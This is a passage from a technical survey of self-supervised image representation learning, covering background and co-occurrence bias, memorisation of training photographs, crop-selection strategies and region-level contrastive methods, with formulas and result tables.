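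Ryali and colleagues found that background augmentation barely changed ImageNet accuracy in supervised training, where it stayed between 76.4% and 76.6% at moderate augmentation strengths. It also didn't help RotNet, a method that trains a network to predict how far an image has been rotated. Neither supervised training nor RotNet compares two images, and Ryali and colleagues suspect that background augmentation helps mainly when a network could otherwise use the background to judge whether two images match.

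Mo and colleagues mix backgrounds more gently. They train an ordinary contrastive network first and use it to make a map M of the regions that distinguish each photograph from others. They then blend photograph x₁ with a background taken from x₂:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = M \odot x_1 + (1 - M) \odot x_2^{\text{background}}$$

where ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. A pixel with M = 0.8 keeps 80% of its original colour, so an error in the map fades part of the object instead of deleting it.

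For MoCo v2, this reduced the gap from 20.6 points to 17.2. Pasting objects with accurate human-made masks reduced it to 12.5, so a large part of the possible improvement depends on finding the object precisely. Ryali and colleagues found that better masks hardly changed ImageNet accuracy. However, their detector may already have been good enough, and ImageNet accuracy is a weaker test of background bias than the gap.

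### Objects without their usual neighbours

Other objects can mislead a network in the same way as backgrounds. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how well vision models recognise an object when its neighbours are unusual. To decide which neighbours are usual, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

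Here p(i) is the share of photographs that contain object i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both. Suppose toasters appear in 1% of photographs, microwaves in 2%, and both in 0.5%. If the two were independent, they would appear together in 0.02%, so the ratio is 25 and the score is 0.61. A score of 0 means two objects appear together as often as they would by chance, and a negative score means they appear together less often than that.

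For each of COCO's 80 object categories, Gairola and colleagues classed the highest-scoring fifth of its neighbours as typical and the lowest-scoring fifth as unusual. They compared photographs containing only typical neighbours with photographs containing only unusual ones. They tested DINOv3 with a linear probe and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. The probe scored 71.8 with typical neighbours and 63.2 with unusual ones.

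Real photographs contain few strange combinations of objects, so the researchers also generated 5,523 realistic scenes, some of which paired objects that never appear together in COCO's training photographs. The difference between typical and unusual neighbours reached 37.2 points when the scene contained four neighbours.

Fine-tuning the whole network on COCO improved its overall scores but didn't remove this weakness. The fine-tuned model scored 92.0 on objects placed alone in unusual settings but 48.0 when they had four unusual neighbours. With four typical neighbours it scored 88.6, so the extra objects can't explain the drop.

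Poor image generation doesn't explain it either. Gairola and colleagues asked people to list the objects in an earlier version of the scenes. People found the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and in 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with objects that never occur with it in COCO. The fine-tuned DINOv3 fell from 98% to 67%.

It is less clear how much of this comes from matching crops. Object detectors trained with labels also did worse when objects appeared beside unusual neighbours, by 5.4 to 9.5 points on COCO, as did CLIP, which learns from images and captions, by 9.5. The scores measure different things, so they don't show which kind of training is worst. DINOv3's classifier was also trained on COCO's labels, and it could have learned to associate forks with knives from them even if the backbone represented the two separately. The experiment does show that a classifier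 built on a very large self-supervised model can still rely on which objects usually appear together.

Gairola and colleagues reduced the problem by pasting unusual objects into the pictures used for fine-tuning. If a is the largest object in a picture, their program chooses an object j to paste with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\,3.5\,A(a,j)}, \qquad A(a,j) = \frac{1-\text{NPMI}(a,j)}{2}$$

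Pairs that never appear together have A set to 1, which gives them a weight of about 33, compared with 5.8 for pairs that appear together as often as chance predicts. With this weighting added, an existing pasting method reduced the average gap from 22.2 points to −0.8 in generated scenes, but only from 5.5 to 3.9 on COCO photographs. The same method already reached −0.7 and 4.1 when objects were chosen without regard to their usual neighbours, so nearly all of the gain came from pasting itself.

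### When the background is the stronger feature

A feature is spurious if it usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether standard augmentations preserve spurious features better than features that do determine the answer. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, most waterbirds appear against water backgrounds and most landbirds against land.

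One study trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of photographs, then tested it on heavily augmented versions. A high error suggests that augmentation makes the two groups look alike. The study compared pairs of groups that share a background but differ in class with pairs that share a class but differ in background. In the other datasets, hair colour correlates with gender, a digit's colour with the digit, and indoor or outdoor settings with cats or dogs.

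| Dataset | Error, same spurious feature (%) | Error, same class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 10.4 | 3.7 |
| Coloured digits | 31.6 | 8.3 |
| Cats and dogs (MetaShift) | 16.3 | 13.6 |
| Waterbirds | 25.3 | 11.2 |

After augmentation, a waterbird over water is easier to confuse with a landbird over water than with a waterbird over land. Augmentation may not explain the whole difference, because telling bird types apart is harder than telling land from water even in unaltered photographs.

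If the errors do reflect the augmentations, balancing the dataset won't fix them. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds each appear equally often over land and water. Two views share both the bird type and the background in 60% of pairs, only the background in 25%, only the bird type in 10% and neither in 5%. The background therefore matches in 85% of pairs and the bird type in 70%. Subtracting the proportion of pairs that don't match gives the background a strength of 0.7 and the bird type 0.4. The background is the stronger feature even though it doesn't predict the bird type in this dataset.

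Hamidieh and colleagues varied how often each group appeared in the training data for SimSiam, which trains without negative pairs, and measured a linear classifier's accuracy on the group it handled worst. Repeating the rarer examples raised that accuracy by 4.1 points on faces but lowered it by 5.3 points on coloured digits and 19.4 points on a version of CIFAR-10 with coloured lines. Removing common examples didn't reliably help either.

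The digit and CIFAR-10 results are partly due to an unusual training choice. Hamidieh and colleagues left out colour jitter, which would have made the colour cue less reliable. The Waterbirds results are hard to interpret because the network averaged only about 52% on a two-way choice, so it had barely learned to tell the birds apart. The pattern is clearer on CIFAR-10 with coloured lines, where average accuracy was about 73% but worst-group accuracy was at most 49%.

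Their strongest evidence comes from Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes in which the surroundings give strong clues to the object. A classifier using SimSiam's features scored 79.5% on ordinary test photographs. When the researchers covered the object with tiles of its surroundings, the classifier still scored 58.1%, compared with about 7% for guessing. These classes are an extreme case because the dataset's makers chose them for how much models rely on their backgrounds.

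As a remedy, Hamidieh and colleagues process the second view with a copy of the network in which the smallest weights of the last layers are set to zero. They hope this removes easily learned features and forces the network to learn others. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 48.3% to 56.3% on Waterbirds and from 42.3% to 79.6% on cats and dogs. With SimCLR, the gain on cats and dogs was much smaller, from 45.5% to 59.3%. On Hard ImageNet, one version reduced accuracy with the object covered from 58.1% to 52.1% while losing 1.5 points on ordinary photographs. The method doesn't require knowing the spurious feature in advance, but nobody has shown that it works on the large datasets used to train current models.

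### Memory of a single photograph

*Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that separates learning a general pattern, such as that swans appear with water, from memorising an individual training photograph, which is termed déjà vu memorisation. A network has memorised a photograph if it connects one particular patch of water with a black swan, when that patch could equally well have surrounded a turtle or a submarine.

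The test uses two networks trained in the same way on different photographs:

1. Split ImageNet into three sets, A, B and X, with no photographs in common.
2. Train one network on A and another on B.
3. Take a photograph from A and cut out the largest piece of background that doesn't touch the box around the object.
4. Give this background to the network trained on A, and find the photographs in X with the most similar features.
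5. Use the labels of those photographs to guess the missing object.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the network trained on B, which has never seen the photograph.

If both networks predict the object correctly, it can probably be inferred from the background, as a basketball can be inferred from a basketball player. If only the network trained on A predicts it correctly, that network has probably memorised the photograph.

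Meehan and colleagues measure the confidence of a guess by how well the retrieved photographs agree:

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where p_c is the share of retrieved photographs with label c. If they all have the same label, the confidence is 0, the highest possible value. Ten photographs with ten different labels would give −2.3. The déjà vu score is the accuracy of the first network on its most confident guesses minus the accuracy of the second network on its own most confident guesses, usually the top 20% for each.

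The VICReg network trained on the photographs was right nearly 95% of the time on the 1% of predictions in which it was most confident. Someone with access to the network could therefore identify the photographs it memorised best. Some memorised associations were more detailed than ImageNet's labels. VICReg used backgrounds with no visible animal to retrieve European badgers for photographs of European badgers and American badgers for photographs of American ones, although ImageNet puts both in one class.

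To estimate how common this is, Meehan and colleagues counted the photographs for which only the first network guessed correctly. For VICReg, these made up more than 15% after 1,000 passes over the data. In under 5% of cases, only the network that had never seen the photograph was right, which must be due to chance. Subtracting these leaves at least 10% of the training photographs memorised. The true share could be higher, because the test only detects memories that reveal the object's class.

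### Why the usual tests miss it

Memorisation grew with longer training. For VICReg trained on 300,000 photographs, the déjà vu score rose from under 10 points after 250 passes to over 30 after 1,000. Over the same period, the gap between a linear probe's accuracy on training and test photographs, a common check for overfitting, changed by only a few points.

The probe can miss this kind of memorisation because it uses whole photographs. If the swan is visible, a classifier can recognise it without using a memorised link between that particular patch of water and the swan. The link becomes noticeable only when the swan is removed from the photograph.

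Memorisation changed little as the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 photographs, while the gap between the probe's training and test accuracy fell by more than half. Meehan and colleagues used 1,000 passes for every set size, so the network processed each photograph equally often. This suggests that repetition matters more than the number of photographs, although they didn't test the two separately over a wide range.

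Memorisation also depends heavily on the training method. VICReg and Barlow Twins, another method without negatives, memorised the most, while SimCLR and BYOL memorised the least. BYOL even scored below a network trained with labels. SimCLR and Barlow Twins had similar linear-probe accuracy, so Barlow Twins' extra memorisation wasn't necessary for good features. Larger networks memorised more. Increasing the weight that VICReg's loss gives to matching the two views greatly reduced the memorisation score and hardly affected test accuracy. This is surprising if matching views creates these memories. Meehan and colleagues have no explanation for why some settings cause so much more memorisation than others.

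Most of these scores come from the projection head. The backbone's scores were much lower, so discarding the head removes much of the problem, as it seems to do with co-occurrence. But the researchers could still reconstruct some training images from the backbone. When they fine-tuned on the same photographs, the score fell during the first passes but rose almost to its original level by the twentieth.

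### Later measurements of memorisation

The two-network test is impractical for large public models because it requires training a second network. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces that network with simpler ways of estimating how well a background predicts the object. Different versions of the test gave very similar overall results. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that public models usually memorised less than similar models trained on part of the same data, so the 2023 figures for VICReg may overstate the problem in models that people download. The results also suggest that more training data reduces memorisation, contrary to the flat scores Meehan and colleagues found, but public models can differ from the test models in other ways too.

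In *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) extended the idea to models trained on captioned images. They used the caption of a training image to retrieve images from a public collection, then checked how many of the objects in the training image also appeared in the retrieved ones. The overlap was greater than ordinary correlations could explain, so this kind of memorisation isn't limited to networks trained to match crops.

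*Déjà vu* tests measure only part of what a model might remember. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) criticises the original test for needing labelled photographs similar to the training set and assuming that training used crops, and proposes a measure based directly on the representations. *Captured by Captions* (2025) adds that counting objects misses other information, such as their arrangement. A model with a low déjà vu score can still retain information about individual training photographs. Meehan and colleagues reconstructed some of them from SimCLR, which had one of the lowest scores.

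## Choosing better crops and better positive pairs

Random crops can lead a network to associate sofas with televisions, or swans with water. The simplest fixes keep one representation for each view and change only how the training program chooses the two views. Some methods locate an object first and crop around it. Others take the second view from a different photograph or a later frame of a video, because cropping a photograph of a truck's front can't show the network its back.

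### Cropping around a likely object

Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Object-aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning*, trained MoCo v2 on 212,753 OpenImages photographs with about 12 objects each. Its mean average precision was 16.5 points lower than that of a network trained with labels. On ImageNet, the gap was 8.7 points, but this was measured in accuracy, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable. Of the six crop-size ranges they tried, MoCo v2's default worked best.

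Their alternative, object-aware cropping, makes a positive pair as follows:

1. Run LOD, an algorithm that looks for objects without using labels, to get up to ten rectangles for each photograph.
2. Pick one rectangle at random.
3. Make a second rectangle by enlarging the first by 10% or 20% of the image size.
4. Take a random crop inside each rectangle.

Both crops now come from the same small region, and the second may include some of the surroundings. This is meant to prevent crops from missing small objects or showing two unrelated ones. It assumes that LOD's rectangles contain real objects and that an object's immediate surroundings are related to it. Because the rectangles are already small, the program also raises the minimum fraction of the rectangle that a crop must cover. On COCO, an average rectangle covers 39% of the photograph, so a minimum of 20% of the photograph becomes 0.2/0.39,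 or about 51%, of the rectangle.

| Training images and test | Ordinary crops | Object-aware crops |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImages subset, classification | 49.8 | 58.6 |
| OpenImages subset, Pascal detection | 51.5 | 53.4 |
| COCO, COCO detection | 38.2 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet, classification | 67.5 | 68.0 |

The gain is largest on cluttered photographs and almost disappears on ImageNet, which is what we would expect if the method fixes a problem caused by clutter. But the nine-point gain comes from classifying whole photographs, and a model can do well on that test while still confusing objects that often appear together. The detection gains, measured after fine-tuning, are under two points.

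The rectangles don't have to be accurate. On the OpenImages subset, human-drawn boxes scored 60.2 and LOD scored 59.1 in the same comparison. It is less clear whether including the surroundings matters. Mishra and colleagues argue that it does, but they report two very different scores for cropping human-drawn boxes without enlarging them, 45.3 in one comparison and 58.9 in another. If the second is right, enlarging the boxes adds only 1.3 points.

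### Letting the network find the object

LOD is a separate algorithm that someone has to run before training. Peng, Wang and colleagues, in *Crafting Better Contrastive Views for Siamese Representation Learning*, use the half-trained network itself. Their method, ContrastiveCrop, has these steps:

1. Train with ordinary random crops for the first fifth of the run.
2. Add up the features of the last convolutional layer at each position in the photograph and rescale the totals to lie between 0 and 1. This gives a heatmap.
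3. Draw the smallest rectangle that contains every position above 0.1.
4. Place the centre of each crop inside this rectangle, favouring positions near its edges.
5. Redraw the rectangles after every further fifth of training.

The crop itself can extend beyond the rectangle, which helps when the rectangle is slightly wrong. For a rectangle that runs from x₀ to x₁, the horizontal position of the centre is

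$$x = x_0 + (x_1 - x_0)\,u, \qquad u \sim \text{Beta}(0.6,\,0.6)$$

and the vertical position follows the same rule. This beta distribution is U-shaped. It puts about 35% of the centres in the outermost tenths of the range, where an even spread would put 20%. Without this step, confining the crops to a rectangle would make the two views more alike and the matching too easy. Tight rectangles have the same effect, and accuracy dropped quickly once Peng and colleagues raised the heatmap threshold above 0.25.

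ContrastiveCrop improved linear-probe accuracy by 0.4 to 2.0 points in all 16 combinations of four methods (SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam) and four small-image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10). On ImageNet, the gain was 0.25 to 1.09 points. After fine-tuning for detection, it was 0.2 points on Pascal and 0.3 on COCO.

The method addresses pairs in which one crop shows the object and the other shows only background. It assumes the photograph has one main object and the network can locate it early in training. Peng and colleagues describe their training datasets as iconic and didn't train on scene-rich images. In a photograph of a kitchen, a single rectangle around everything the network responds to could include both the couch and the refrigerator, so one crop could still show the couch and the other the refrigerator. Mishra and colleagues also doubt that a network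 trained on random crops of cluttered photographs can locate the objects well enough.

### Using the whole photograph

*LeOCLR* (Alkhalefi, Leontidis and Zhong, 2024) makes two random crops of a photograph and matches each one to the uncropped photograph, never to the other crop. Two crops may show different objects, or different parts of the same object, such as a dog's head and its leg, but each crop always has something in common with the full photograph. The method therefore doesn't need to find the objects first.

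After 200 passes over ImageNet, LeOCLR reached 71.7% on a linear probe, compared with 67.5% for MoCo v2. Part of this gain comes from having a third view, since accuracy was still 69.3% when the whole photograph was cropped too. Matching all three views to one another gave only 67.7%, so the choice of which views to match also seems to matter. When trained and fine-tuned on COCO, LeOCLR raised the detection score from 37.6 to 39.1, about the same gain as object-aware cropping.

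It is harder to explain why this should keep different objects apart, because LeOCLR pulls a crop of the couch and a crop of the refrigerator towards the same picture of the kitchen. This can still make their representations similar indirectly.

### Multi-crop and its constrained form

Multi-crop adds several small crops to the usual two large ones. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020), which introduced SwAV, also proposed multi-crop and reported gains of 2 to 4 points on ImageNet for SimCLR and two clustering methods. DINO's local crops are a version of multi-crop.

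Van Gansbeke and colleagues adapted multi-crop to MoCo v2 and trained the model on COCO. The two large crops each cover 20% to 100% of the photograph, at 160 by 160 pixels. The small ones each cover 5% to 14%, at 96 by 96. One large crop serves as the anchor, and training matches all the other crops to it. The low resolution limits the computation, since two large crops and five small ones contain slightly fewer pixels than two ordinary crops at 224 by 224.

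In the constrained form, the program redraws any small crop with less than 20% of its area inside the anchor. The two views therefore always share some pixels, but they may not show the same object.

Van Gansbeke and colleagues then added other changes one at a time. The table gives their results after 200 passes over COCO. Each row includes all the changes above it.

| Change | Pascal classification | ImageNet (%) | Pascal segmentation |
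|---|---|---|---|
| Two crops | 76.1 | 49.3 | 66.2 |
| Multi-crop | 81.3 | 53.4 | 69.9 |
| Constrained multi-crop | 82.1 | 54.0 | 70.2 |
| Second network follows the first faster | 82.8 | 54.8 | 70.9 |
| Stronger augmentations | 83.7 | 55.5 | 71.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.1 | 55.9 | 71.9 |

Multi-crop alone accounts for more than half of the nine-point gain on Pascal classification, and the overlap rule adds less than a point. Among the later steps, the stronger augmentations are not free of labels, because they come partly from AutoAugment, a set of alterations that other researchers selected using ImageNet's labels.

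Multi-crop addresses almost the opposite problem from object-aware cropping. Van Gansbeke and colleagues argue that two large crops overlap so much that the network can match them by the most distinctive part of the picture and ignore the rest. A small crop might show any part, so the anchor's representation has to include information about every part. Multi-crop assumes nothing about where the objects are.

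Results with frozen features support this explanation. Van Gansbeke and colleagues divided Pascal photographs into segments and used the features to find similar segments in other photographs. Multi-crop raised the average IoU across 21 classes from 28.1 to 35.1. Since this test compares parts of photographs, a network can't do well on it just by recognising the kind of scene.

Multi-crop's advantage comes partly from faster learning, because each photograph provides more pairs per pass. After 800 passes, ordinary MoCo v2 reached 81.0 on Pascal classification, almost as high as multi-crop after 200. Constrained multi-crop reached 84.0, so its lead over ordinary MoCo v2 shrank from at least six points to three.

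### Different tests favour different crop sizes

Sunagad and colleagues varied crop size more systematically in *Two Global Crops Suffice*. They trained DINO on ImageNet with two global crops and no local ones, and made both crops cover the same fixed share of the photograph. The last column of the table gives the smallest possible overlap between two square crops of that size in a square photograph, as a share of either crop.

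| Test | Best crop area | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 40% | 18% |
| Matching points on different objects of one kind | 60% | 50% |
| Matching points on one object from different angles | 72% | 67% |

Depth estimation, pose estimation, tracking and segmentation also worked best with crops of at least 60% of the image. Tasks that depend on position benefit from views that share more of the picture than is best for classification. Choosing the crop size by ImageNet accuracy would therefore give crops that are too small for dense tasks.

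The pattern is less clear when crop sizes vary at random, as they do in practice. Classification was then best with a minimum crop area of 24%. Matching points on different objects was best with a minimum of 60%, where classification was 4.5 points below its peak. But matching points on a single object was best with a minimum of 32%, far below its optimum with fixed sizes.

DINO's local crops help classification far more than point matching, and part of the classification gain comes from having more views. Two extra global crops raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 72.4% to 74.6%, about a third of the gain from eight local crops. Local crops couldn't replace the second global crop. With one global and eight local crops, the score for matching points on different objects was 10.6, about a third of the score with two global crops alone.

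The small effect of local crops on point matching is hard to reconcile with the large improvement that Van Gansbeke and colleagues found in segment retrieval. They trained MoCo v2 with a ResNet on COCO, whereas Sunagad and colleagues used DINO with a transformer. Small crops may also be more useful in scenes, where they can make a network represent objects it would otherwise ignore. On ImageNet, most crops of an image show the same object. Neither experiment tested this explanation. Because Sunagad and colleagues trained only on ImageNet, 60% may not be the best crop size for cluttered photographs. Qin and colleagues got better detection results on COCO with smaller crops.

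### Borrowing a similar photograph

Cropping and recolouring a photograph can't turn a sitting dog into a running one, or one breed into another. A network could learn from such differences if training paired each photograph of a dog with photographs of other dogs, but without labels the program has to estimate which photographs show dogs.

The last row of the Van Gansbeke table uses the network's own features to guess. Alongside MoCo's queue of negatives, Van Gansbeke and colleagues added a second queue with the backbone's features for the same photographs. For each view, the program finds the 20 most similar entries in that queue and treats those photographs as additional positives:

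$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{same photo}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{neighbours}}$$

The second term is the usual contrastive loss, averaged over the 20 neighbours. Its weight must not be too high, because at 0.8 the Pascal classification score fell to 80.7, below the 82.8 reached without neighbours.

The choice of features used to find neighbours also matters. Searching with the backbone's features gave 84.2, while searching with the projection head's output gave 82.8, no better than leaving the neighbours out. This fits Aubret and colleagues' finding that the head reflects which objects appear together more strongly than the backbone does. For example, a search using the head might return a photograph of a table when given one of a chair.

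Other methods differ mainly in how many neighbours they use. *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes NNCLR, which pairs a view with its single nearest neighbour, and Mean Shift, which uses several to make the positives more varied. All of these methods rely on the network already placing photographs of the same kind of object near each other. If the network uses water to recognise swans, the nearest neighbours of a swan photograph may be other photographs of water, and training on them could strengthen its reliance on water.

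### Pairs from video

Video shows an object from different angles without anyone labelling it. In 2020, Purushwalkam and Gupta tried learning from video with TrackingNet, a set of about 30,000 videos for testing object trackers. Their baseline was MoCo v2 trained on separate frames, with two crops of each frame as the positive pair. They then paired each frame with one at least 40 frames away in the same video, still applying the usual crops and colour changes.

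Whole frames often contain several objects, so they also built a version that follows regions:

1. Use selective search, an older method that proposes likely objects without labels, to find up to 300 regions in each frame.
2. Compare the regions in successive frames using the baseline network's features.
3. Link the best matches into tracks, and keep those whose combined similarity is high enough.
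4. Pair the first region of a track with the last, and give this second loss the same weight as the loss for whole frames.

The table compares these with a version that used human-annotated tracks. The last two columns are the invariance scores for each network's ten best units.

| Positive pairs | ImageNet (%) | Single Pascal objects | Viewpoint | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crops of one frame | 30.3 | 70.9 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
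| Two frames | 29.3 | 72.2 | 83.9 | 79.9 |
| Two frames and tracked regions | 36.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| Two frames and annotated tracks | 37.5 | 76.2 | 84.8 | 81.5 |

Using two frames of a video as a positive pair gives most of the gain in viewpoint invariance but lowers ImageNet accuracy and occlusion invariance. Two frames of a street taken several seconds apart may share even fewer objects than two crops of one frame. Accuracy improves only when regions tracked across frames are added, and rough automatic tracks work nearly as well as tracks drawn by people.

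The video may not account for all of the higher accuracy, because the tracked regions also give the network close-up pictures of objects. Training on objects cut out of COCO improved the recognition of single objects without any video. Purushwalkam and Gupta didn't test a control that paired two crops of the same region in the same frame.

Video pairs supply the viewpoint changes that ordinary augmentations lack, and tracking reduces the mixing of objects within a frame. Tracking relies on selective search to find the objects and on the baseline's features to follow them. TrackingNet makes this easier because each of its videos contains something worth tracking. Hours of unselected street video might give much worse tracks.

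### Pairs with the same label

In *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Alkhalefi, Leontidis and Zhong (2025) tested how much it would help if a program could always find another photograph of the same kind of object. They spent six months matching photographs by hand within 187 labelled ImageNet classes, which gave them 29,359 pairs, such as two tow trucks in different places. For comparison, they trained the same methods on 29,359 single photographs from the same classes, using two altered copies of each as the positive pair.

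The hand-made pairs address the network's reliance on backgrounds and incidental details. Two different trucks usually share only the features common to trucks, whereas two crops of one truck may also share the road and a sticker on its door.

With SimCLR, same-class pairs raised linear-probe accuracy on STL-10 from 81.8% to 85.6%. With VICReg the gain was smaller, from 85.5% to 87.0%. Training SimCLR four times as long still gave a gain of about four points. When random cropping was the only augmentation, same-class pairs raised accuracy on a ten-class test from 24.3% to 64.2%. Two photographs of different trucks already differ in colour and lighting, so the network can't match them by their colour histograms.

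The comparison isn't quite even, because a pair of different photographs uses twice as many photographs as a pair of altered copies. The researchers leave a stricter control to future work, but their tests with smaller datasets partly provide one. SimCLR scored 81.7% with 50 pairs per class, which contain at most 100 different photographs, and 79.0% with 100 single photographs per class. The extra photographs therefore probably explain some of the gain, but not all of it.

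The more important limitation is that the pairs come from people who knew the labels. Moummad and colleagues call training with label-defined pairs supervised contrastive learning, and treat it as an upper bound on what methods without labels can achieve. The 2025 study estimates how much perfect pairing would help, but doesn't show that a network could find such pairs itself. The study also used classes that overlap with those in STL-10 and CIFAR. The ordinary pairs came from the same classes, so the overlap doesn't directly favour either kind of pair, but the gain could be smaller for kinds of object missing from the training photographs.

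Even correct labels may not guarantee good positive pairs. When Sunagad and colleagues trained DINO on pairs of crops from different photographs of the same ImageNet class, linear-probe accuracy fell from 72.6% to 38.3%, and the model's ability to match points on objects collapsed. DINO's loss function can't be the whole explanation, because same-class pairs raised DINO's accuracy on STL-10 from 79.2% to 82.1% in the 2025 study. However, that accuracy was measured after fine-tuning, which can hide serious damage to the features. The 2025 pairs were also matched by eye, whereas two photographs that share only a label may show one dog's face and another dog's back.

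## Matching regions instead of whole views

Even with better crops, the loss still compares one list of numbers per view. If a view shows a couch and a table, that list has to describe both. Region-level methods keep separate features for different parts of a view, so training can match the couch with the couch and the table with the table across views.

### How one list mixes two objects

A ResNet-50 turns a view of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with 2,048 numbers. SimCLR and MoCo average the 49 positions and compare only the averages.

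Suppose two-thirds of one view's positions fall on a couch and one-third on a table, and the other view has the reverse. Let c be the cosine similarity between the network's couch features and its table features, and suppose both have the same length. Leaving out the projection head, the similarity of the two averages is

$$\frac{4+5c}{5+4c}$$

If the couch and table features are unrelated, c is 0 and the two views have a similarity of 0.8. Raising c to 0.5 raises the similarity to 0.93, and identical features raise it to 1. The network can therefore lower its loss by making the couch and table features more alike. It can also do so by adding information about the room to the features at every position. Geusen and Konukoglu (2026) argue in *Mask-Supervised Object-Centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* that matching whole views of a scene encourages this, so that each patch describes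 its surroundings more than the object it covers.

### Matching locations

The simplest alternative is to skip the averaging. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Dense Contrastive Learning for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*, introduced DenseCL, which adds a second projection head to MoCo v2. This head gives a separate output for each position on an S by S grid. The dense loss, as *HoughCL* (2021) describes it, is the ordinary contrastive loss averaged over all the positions:

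$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dense}} = \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i=1}^{S^2} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{a_i^{\top} b_i/\tau}}{e^{a_i^{\top} b_i/\tau} + \sum_k e^{a_i^{\top} n_k/\tau}}$$

Here a_i is the output at position i in one view, b_i is its match in the other view, and the n_k are the negatives. The total loss is a weighted average of this loss and the ordinary loss for whole views.

For a photograph of a couch beside a table, one step might go like this:

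1. The program makes two crops. The first shows the whole couch and the edge of the table, and the second shows the table and one arm of the couch.
2. For a position on the couch arm in the first view, the program finds the position in the second view with the most similar features. This is usually on the same arm.
3. For a position on the edge of the table, it finds a match on the table.
4. The loss pulls each position towards its match, so it gives the network no reason to make the couch resemble the table.

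But the far end of the couch is missing from the second crop. The program still picks the most similar position it can find, which might be on the table, and the loss pulls the two together. *Exploring Set Similarity for Dense Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2021) says such matches are often noisy because many positions have misleading features, so it compares sets of positions to make matching more reliable.

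The gains from DenseCL are modest. In *Depth-Guided Contrastive Learning for 2D Representations with 3D Spatial Awareness*, Zeng and Vergauwen (2026) compare networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for detection on COCO. After 200 pretraining passes, DenseCL scored 40.3 and MoCo v2 scored 39.2. But MoCo v2 reached 40.4 after 800 passes, so longer training improved detection about as much as the dense loss did.

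### Matching segments

Hénaff, Koppula and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Visual Pretraining with Contrastive Detection*, avoid forced matches by dividing each photograph into segments before training. Their method, DetCon, works as follows:

1. Run the Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher (FH) algorithm, which repeatedly merges neighbouring regions with similar pixels and needs no labels.
2. Crop and resize the segments together with the photograph, so that the program can track each segment from one view to the other.
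3. Average the features inside each segment and pass the result through the projection head.
4. Match each segment with the same segment in the other view. Other segments from the same photograph serve as negatives, as do segments from other photographs.
5. Skip any segment that appears in only one view.

The average for segment m is

$$h_m = \frac{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,h_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}}$$

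where h_ij holds the features at grid position (i, j) and m_ij is the share of that position covered by the segment. If FH outlines the couch and the table correctly, the table is now a negative for the couch, and the loss directly pushes the two apart.

After 200 passes over ImageNet, DetCon gave better COCO detection than SimCLR did after 1,000, and each training step took about 5% more computation. To find the source of the gain, Hénaff and colleagues pretrained on COCO and then trained a detector on the frozen features. SimCLR scored 31.6, DetCon with one FH segment per photograph scored 31.2, and DetCon with 16 segments scored 33.4. Repeating the whole view 16 times made no difference, so the gain comes from comparing many different regions of each photograph.

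More accurate segments helped further and changed which parts of contrastive learning were necessary. The table gives detection scores with frozen features for FH segments and human-drawn outlines.

| Training | FH segments | Human outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Two views, negatives from the whole batch | 33.6 | 37.0 |
| Two views, negatives from 1/128 of the batch | 32.2 | 38.5 |
| One view, negatives from 1/128 of the batch | 27.7 | 38.8 |

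With human outlines, the network could learn by matching features from within the same object, without a second augmented view. Hénaff and colleagues suggest that objects in the same photograph make especially good negatives because they share the lighting and background, so the network can't use those cues to tell them apart. With FH segments, some of these negatives belong to the same object, and the loss pushes apart features that should stay together. The comparison favours human outlines, though, because the annotators had marked the same kinds of object that the detector later had to find.

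FH relies on low-level similarity between pixels, so it may separate a striped cushion from a plain couch. *CYBORGS* (Wang, Zhao and Gao, 2022) rebuilds the segments from the network's own features every 100 passes. It clusters the features into 2 to 256 groups, choosing the number at random for each batch. The paper tests different kinds of segment by pretraining on COCO and fine-tuning for segmentation on COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with labels for both objects and backgrounds.

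| Segments used in pretraining | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| Whole view | 15.9 |
| 5 by 5 grid | 18.7 |
| FH | 27.7 |
| Object boxes found without labels | 29.0 |
| Rebuilt during training | 33.6 |
| Human outlines | 35.2 |

Rebuilding the segments closes most of the gap between FH and human outlines, but the results are sensitive to the settings. Fixing the number of clusters at 81 lowered Pascal detection from 58.0 to 42.5, and rebuilding every 10 passes lowered it to 52.6. The segments also don't account for all of the gain, because CYBORGS combines features from three stages of the network. The best single stage scored 55.8, compared with 55.5 for BYOL, which uses no segments.

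### Learning the groups during training

SlotCon, which Xin Wen and others introduced in 2022, learns the grouping along with the features. It uses prototypes, learned lists of numbers that each represent one kind of region. Positions that resemble the same prototype form a group, and the network averages their features into one list, called a slot. Training then matches slots across the two views. All photographs share the same prototypes, so couches from different homes can end up in the same group.

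Zeng and Vergauwen give scores for several methods pretrained on COCO and then fine-tuned.

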